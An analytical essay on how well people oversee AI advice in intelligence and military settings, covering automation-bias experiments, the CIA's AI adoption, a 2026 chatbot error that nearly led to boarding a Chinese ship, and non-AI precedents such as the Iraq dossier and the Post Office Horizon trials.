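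Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

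The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. In their model, a score of *x* changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

which gives 16 percent only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the formula gives roughly 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. Few participants were anywhere near the top, and only 25 answered both of the knowledge questions correctly.

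Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily automation bias. A more relevant result concerns people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When the AI's advice could have changed whether they were right, those with little AI background used it correctly about 50 percent of the time, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This fits the idea that knowledge of AI helps, but Horowitz and Kahn didn't train anyone, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

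A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed their answer to match the AI's about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the younger survey group.

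Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all these trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce under-reliance. That conclusion is doubtful because participants who were right from the start and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting the AI's advice. The number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

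A rough adjustment is possible if we assume that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public) and that half of the advice was right. On those assumptions, the cadets accepted about half of the AI's valid corrections and the public about a fifth, so the cadets may have been better both at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice. The cadets' catch rate would be about 70 percent and their wrongful override rate about 12 percent, a ratio of nearly 6. That is about twice the ratio for the dermatology physicians, but the cadets' task was much easier to check, and an AI that is wrong half the time is very different from a superhuman one.

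Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets, who were at an American academy, took the survey in 2025, while the public, drawn from nine countries, took it in 2022. To measure the effect of training, West Point could give a course on AI to a random half of its cadets before the test and to the other half afterwards.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response in their favour, and trusting a well-tested adviser more would often be reasonable in real life. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An accreditation programme like the one Hughes and colleagues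 propose could therefore strongly influence officers, and mislead them if the tests behind it are poor.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Agencies are adopting AI without waiting for better evidence. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency also ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025. In the next few years it plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

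Ellis said the AI won't do the analysts' thinking. But a key judgement is a report's main conclusion, and an analyst who starts from an AI's draft hasn't formed her own view first. The CIA could ask her to record a one-line judgement and a probability before she sees the draft, as in the proposal for accountants.

Using AI to check drafts against ICD 203's standards may make reports comply more consistently, but it may also make compliance weaker evidence of good analysis. When a person writes a report with clear caveats and well-developed alternatives, these are some evidence that she has thought the problem through, but an AI can produce them for any conclusion, including a wrong one.

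Ellis also said the CIA wants several AI suppliers so that no single company can restrict how the agency uses the technology. Having several suppliers might also reduce capture, since an analyst with an alternative has less reason to defend a poor tool.

CIA director John Ratcliffe has argued that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach to adopting AI. He plans to move fast and correct mistakes along the way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). That should work for translation, where a linguist can find errors the same day, but it will work badly for questions that nobody can check, such as what foreign leaders intend.

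### Essays by intelligence professionals

In 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published several essays on these changes. They are arguments by people who know the work, and none of the claims below is supported by measurements of how AI affects analysts.

Debora Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* is the essay most concerned with junior analysts. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues that writing with AI reduces the exchanges with mentors through which new analysts learn to think analytically and develop judgement. A junior analyst could write as many reports as before and still not hear a senior colleague explain why a source is suspect, so this problem differs from losing a skill through lack of practice. Agencies could look for early signs of it by counting how often seniors comment on juniors' drafts before and after adopting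 AI tools.

Pfaff also wants analysts to mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts they used, which is much more than participants in the Turing study thought necessary. Her case rests partly on the claim that AI can't think or create new knowledge, and she cites language models' own answers as support. Those answers are weak evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the theorems AI proved in 2026, but her point about mentoring doesn't depend on the claim.

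Martin, writing under a pen name in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On this view, officials have always relied on work they couldn't do themselves. An analyst who uses AI delegates part of that work again, perhaps without the knowledge of the official who first delegated it.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms reward fast, easily readable work, and so gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error, which makes the argument hard to test. One possible sign would be that analysts report low confidence, or say they don't know, less often on questions that have not become easier.

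Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says AI platforms are already beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence directly, though it predicts that trusted analysts will become more valuable as a result. Officials who query a platform themselves get an answer in seconds but may not know which sources it left out. ICD 203 makes analysts responsible for telling them, and agencies will have to decide who has that duty when no analyst wrote the answer.

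## Cases in which the interpreter failed or was pressured

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst passed a wrong AI answer to officials who were about to act on it. Officials can ask an analyst how they know something, but these officials did not ask until American forces were close to boarding a Chinese ship. CNN revealed the incident that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). It is probably the clearest public case of an interpreter failing in this way.

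### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of an analyst in US special operations who had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst entered the information into a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

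At each stage, someone lost a chance to catch the error or to tell the next reader where the claim came from.

| Stage | What was missing | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combines its sources | A clear link between the conclusion and the evidence | Whether the chatbot cited anything |
| The analyst accepts the answer | An effective check of what the cargo was | How much time the analyst had |
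| AI formats the report | Any obvious sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo | Whether the report mentioned AI at all |
| The report circulates | A second person who tested the claim | Whether anyone reviewed the report |
| The military plans the boarding | An early question about the source | Who finally asked, and why |

The formatting may have done the most harm. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander who received a page of chatbot text would have known where it came from. The analyst could have prevented the confusion by adding one sentence saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it.

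Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. If the military always makes such a check before boarding a ship, its procedures worked, though dangerously late. But if the check happened only because one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

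Since officials found the error in time, the analyst could probably have found it too. The incident meets only half of the test for meaningful oversight, because officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, but until then the commanders didn't know what the advice was based on. The same check might not work on superhuman output, because officials could discover that an AI had produced it and still be unable to tell whether it was right.

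This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1993 the US accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. AI may have reduced the number of people it takes, since a single analyst can now turn raw data into a finished-looking report without a colleague reading a draft.

### What rests on anonymous sources

Almost everything known about the incident comes from CNN's unnamed sources. A long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many of them supported each claim. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started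 a war.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The four sources may also have heard about the incident from the same colleagues, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of this uncertainty disappeared as other outlets retold the story. ynet attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. It also describes the analyst as working at Special Operations Command with information from its Pacific branch, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch itself. These changes are small, but they show that journalists can drop caveats much as intelligence staff do.

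Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. No findings appear to have been published by early December 2026.

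*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive) reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, without saying how many. *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026) reports that several of the sources said younger analysts tend to rely on AI uncritically. That would fit the worry that trainees who start with AI never learn to judge its answers, but it could also just reflect how older colleagues tend to see younger ones.

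### A correction that never reached commanders

The senators also want an investigation of a late February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. An interpreter seems to have noticed the problem years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst saw in 2019 that a site listed as an Iranian naval facility had changed; by the time of the strike, it was an elementary school.

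The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. AI's part in this strike is hard to establish. Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but The Decoder doesn't report that the school was one of them. If it was, a better model working from the same database could have made the same mistake. A person would have had to notice that the records were old while the system was suggesting a target about every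 86 seconds on average.

Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The military may therefore have had too few qualified interpreters even before it gave them an AI to supervise.

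### The caveats about Iraq's weapons

British intelligence lost important caveats in 2002, in a case that did not involve AI. That September, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes to explain why it considered Iraq a threat. After the 2003 invasion turned up no stockpiles, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the intelligence and published its findings as the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004).

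The interpreters were the members and staff of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees assessments for ministers. In March 2002 the JIC described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". When Blair presented the dossier to Parliament six months later, he called the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

Butler's committee traced several caveats that had disappeared along the way:

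| Caveat | Where it disappeared |
|---|---|
| The intelligence was limited, and many judgements were inferences | Between the JIC's assessments and the dossier |
| The claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes was thought to refer to battlefield munitions | In the JIC's own assessment, and then in the dossier |
| Defence intelligence experts doubted the firm statements about chemical weapons production | Within the defence intelligence staff, before publication |

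The experts had doubts, but their managers believed that a new secret report settled the matter. The experts were not allowed to read it. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Butler's committee thought that the experts should have seen the report, and that the dossier made a stronger claim about chemical weapons production than the evidence justified.

Most ministers had little chance to find the missing caveats. Officials wrote good papers on Iraq, but the Cabinet never discussed them. Ministers outside a small inner circle relied largely on what Blair and two or three colleagues told them, so they depended on those speakers to mention the caveats.

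Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion. It concluded that the dossier's judgements went as far as the intelligence supported, but no further. It also found that publishing the dossier with the JIC's authority led people to rely on the intelligence more than it justified. The ship report's standard format may likewise have led its readers to rely on it too much.

Apparently only one analyst stood between the chatbot and the readers of the ship report, while many experienced officials worked on the Iraq dossier. A second reviewer might have caught the chatbot's mistake. More reviewers would have helped with the dossier only if they could see the underlying reports and had the authority to object.

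Butler's committee also recommended that the JIC's chairman be someone senior and "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in his last job. A chairman who expects no further promotion has less reason to become one of Prendergast's yes men. An agency could apply the same rule to whoever signs off its most important AI-based advice.

### The dispute over the CIA's independence

In 2026, the CIA's leaders and their critics both said that politics had distorted intelligence analysis, but they disagreed about who was responsible. On 20 February, the CIA (2026) announced in a press release that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products from the past decade to be retracted or substantively revised. It said they fell short of the standards for analysis and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified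 the products, and an internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed.

The board reviewed about 300 analyses, according to New York Times figures in Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), and objected to about 6 percent of them. The CIA retracted 17 of those and revised two.

The CIA released redacted versions of three of the 19 reports. One from 2021 covered women's role in violent white extremism, one from 2015 described pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one from 2020 warned that contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development. KION's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) notes that they came out under Biden, Obama and Trump respectively. This is some evidence against the idea that the CIA was only attacking Trump's predecessors.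 But many of the 19 dealt with diversity or related social issues, which suggests that the CIA may have objected to their subject as much as their quality.

Critics say the review was itself political. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* calls the retracted analysis apparently sound. In February 2025, Trump had appointed new members to the board, including the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller (The Signal, *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias*, 2026). Senator Warner objected that the board was no substitute for the CIA's independent judgement (The Independent, *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*).

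Neither side has established its case. Analysts can try to please any president, so some may have chosen topics or conclusions to suit an earlier administration. But the CIA's press release identifies no factual errors in the three reports it names, and a board chosen by the president can't easily show that its own review was neutral. In a fairer test, outside experts would grade the 19 products, mixed with a random sample of the others, on sourcing and reasoning, without knowing which ones the board had picked. If the 19 scored no worse, the CIA's stated reasons would be hard to defend.

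The critics are more concerned about the effect on other analysts. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that analysts may learn from the retractions which conclusions are acceptable. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) similarly contends that intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs.

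Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) discusses a survey in which CIA analysts expressed concern that political influence was compromising objectivity. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* reports that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, says there is evidence that analysts hesitate to write about topics they think might be controversial. The survey measures analysts' fears rather than what they wrote, and Himes is a political opponent of the administration.

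Silence is hard to prove because it leaves no documents. Investigators could compare how many reports on sensitive subjects analysts wrote, and how many officials requested, before and after the dismissals. If reports fell while requests held steady, Curlee would probably be right, but if both fell, analysts might just be following their readers' interests.

No published account suggests that AI played a part in the 19 products. But an analyst who fears for her job has the same reason to hold back an unwelcome finding whether it came from an informant or a model. AI could also help leaders pressure analysts more efficiently. The CIA plans to use AI to compare drafts with its analytic standards, and if its leaders changed what counts as political bias, the software could apply the new definition to every draft before a human editor saw it.

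### Fujitsu's engineer and the Post Office trials

Interpreters can also be too close to a supplier. The best-documented example involves conventional accounting software, not AI. From 1999, British Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

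Judges and juries couldn't examine the Horizon software themselves, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. In several cases, Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon, was the expert who explained it to the court. He gave evidence at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

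In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon and had not told the courts. He advised the Post Office not to use Jenkins as an expert again. The defendants' lawyers did not see this advice until 2020. By then the High Court had ruled that the older version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others.

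Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. Whatever his motives, the courts had no independent person who knew the system as well as he did. Misra's defence had its own expert, but he depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for data. The supplier in Tirole's model has to win over a separate supervisor, whereas in this case the supplier's employee was already doing the supervisor's job.

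The Post Office also tried to influence what Fujitsu's witnesses wrote. The inquiry saw a 2006 draft statement in which Jenkins described system failures as normal occurrences. A Post Office investigator objected that the wording could help the sub-postmaster blame the system. An interpreter can therefore face pressure from the supplier and the customer at once, particularly when both would lose money and reputation if the system proved faulty.

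Even an honest engineer could have misled a jury by quoting the system's overall accuracy. That figure is a poor guide here for the same reason as with the flagged social media accounts. Suppose a system keeps monthly accounts for 12,000 branches and shows a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The engineer can truthfully testify that the system is right 99.99 percent of the time, yet it will produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 30 sub-postmasters a year do steal, and every shortfall leads to a prosecution, about a third of the defendants will be innocent.

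No case of an AI supplier capturing a government's interpreter appears to be documented in this much detail. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof depended on the company for access and still criticised its material. The absence of known cases isn't very reassuring, because the Horizon evidence took two decades to emerge, and then only through lawsuits and an inquiry that could demand internal emails. Governments have used today's AI systems for just a few years, often in secret.

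### Why cases can't give an error rate

Case reports are useful for showing how a failure happens. The ship incident suggests that AI formatting can hide AI's part in the analysis, and the Minab strike shows that a correct warning can be stored in a database its intended readers never open. Experiments with written vignettes would probably not reveal either problem.

These cases are much less useful for judging how often interpreters fail. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports US commands circulate, so the ship report could be the only failure in 100,000 reports or one of hundreds of failures, most of them harmless. Errors that interpreters catch are even harder to see, because an analyst who notices that a chatbot has misread a manifest deletes the answer and no reporter hears about it.

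The errors that become public are also unrepresentative. A false alarm that sends up aircraft attracts attention, but if an AI wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons parts and the analyst agreed, the mistake might never become known. Hindsight also distorts these cases, because the 2019 note about Minab looks decisive now but may have been one of thousands that analysts had filed.

An agency could measure what case reports leave out by having interpreters log every AI error they correct and by auditing a random sample of the reports they release. If the logs show 40 corrected errors for every 1,000 reports, and auditors find 10 more per 1,000 in the released reports, the interpreters caught 40 of 50 errors, or 80 percent. The auditors would also have to check the logged corrections, since some would probably be wrongful overrides. The agency would need a fairly large sample, because finding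 5 errors in 500 reports would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent. Where nobody can establish the right answer, auditors could still check whether each report disclosed the AI's role and kept the analyst's caveats.
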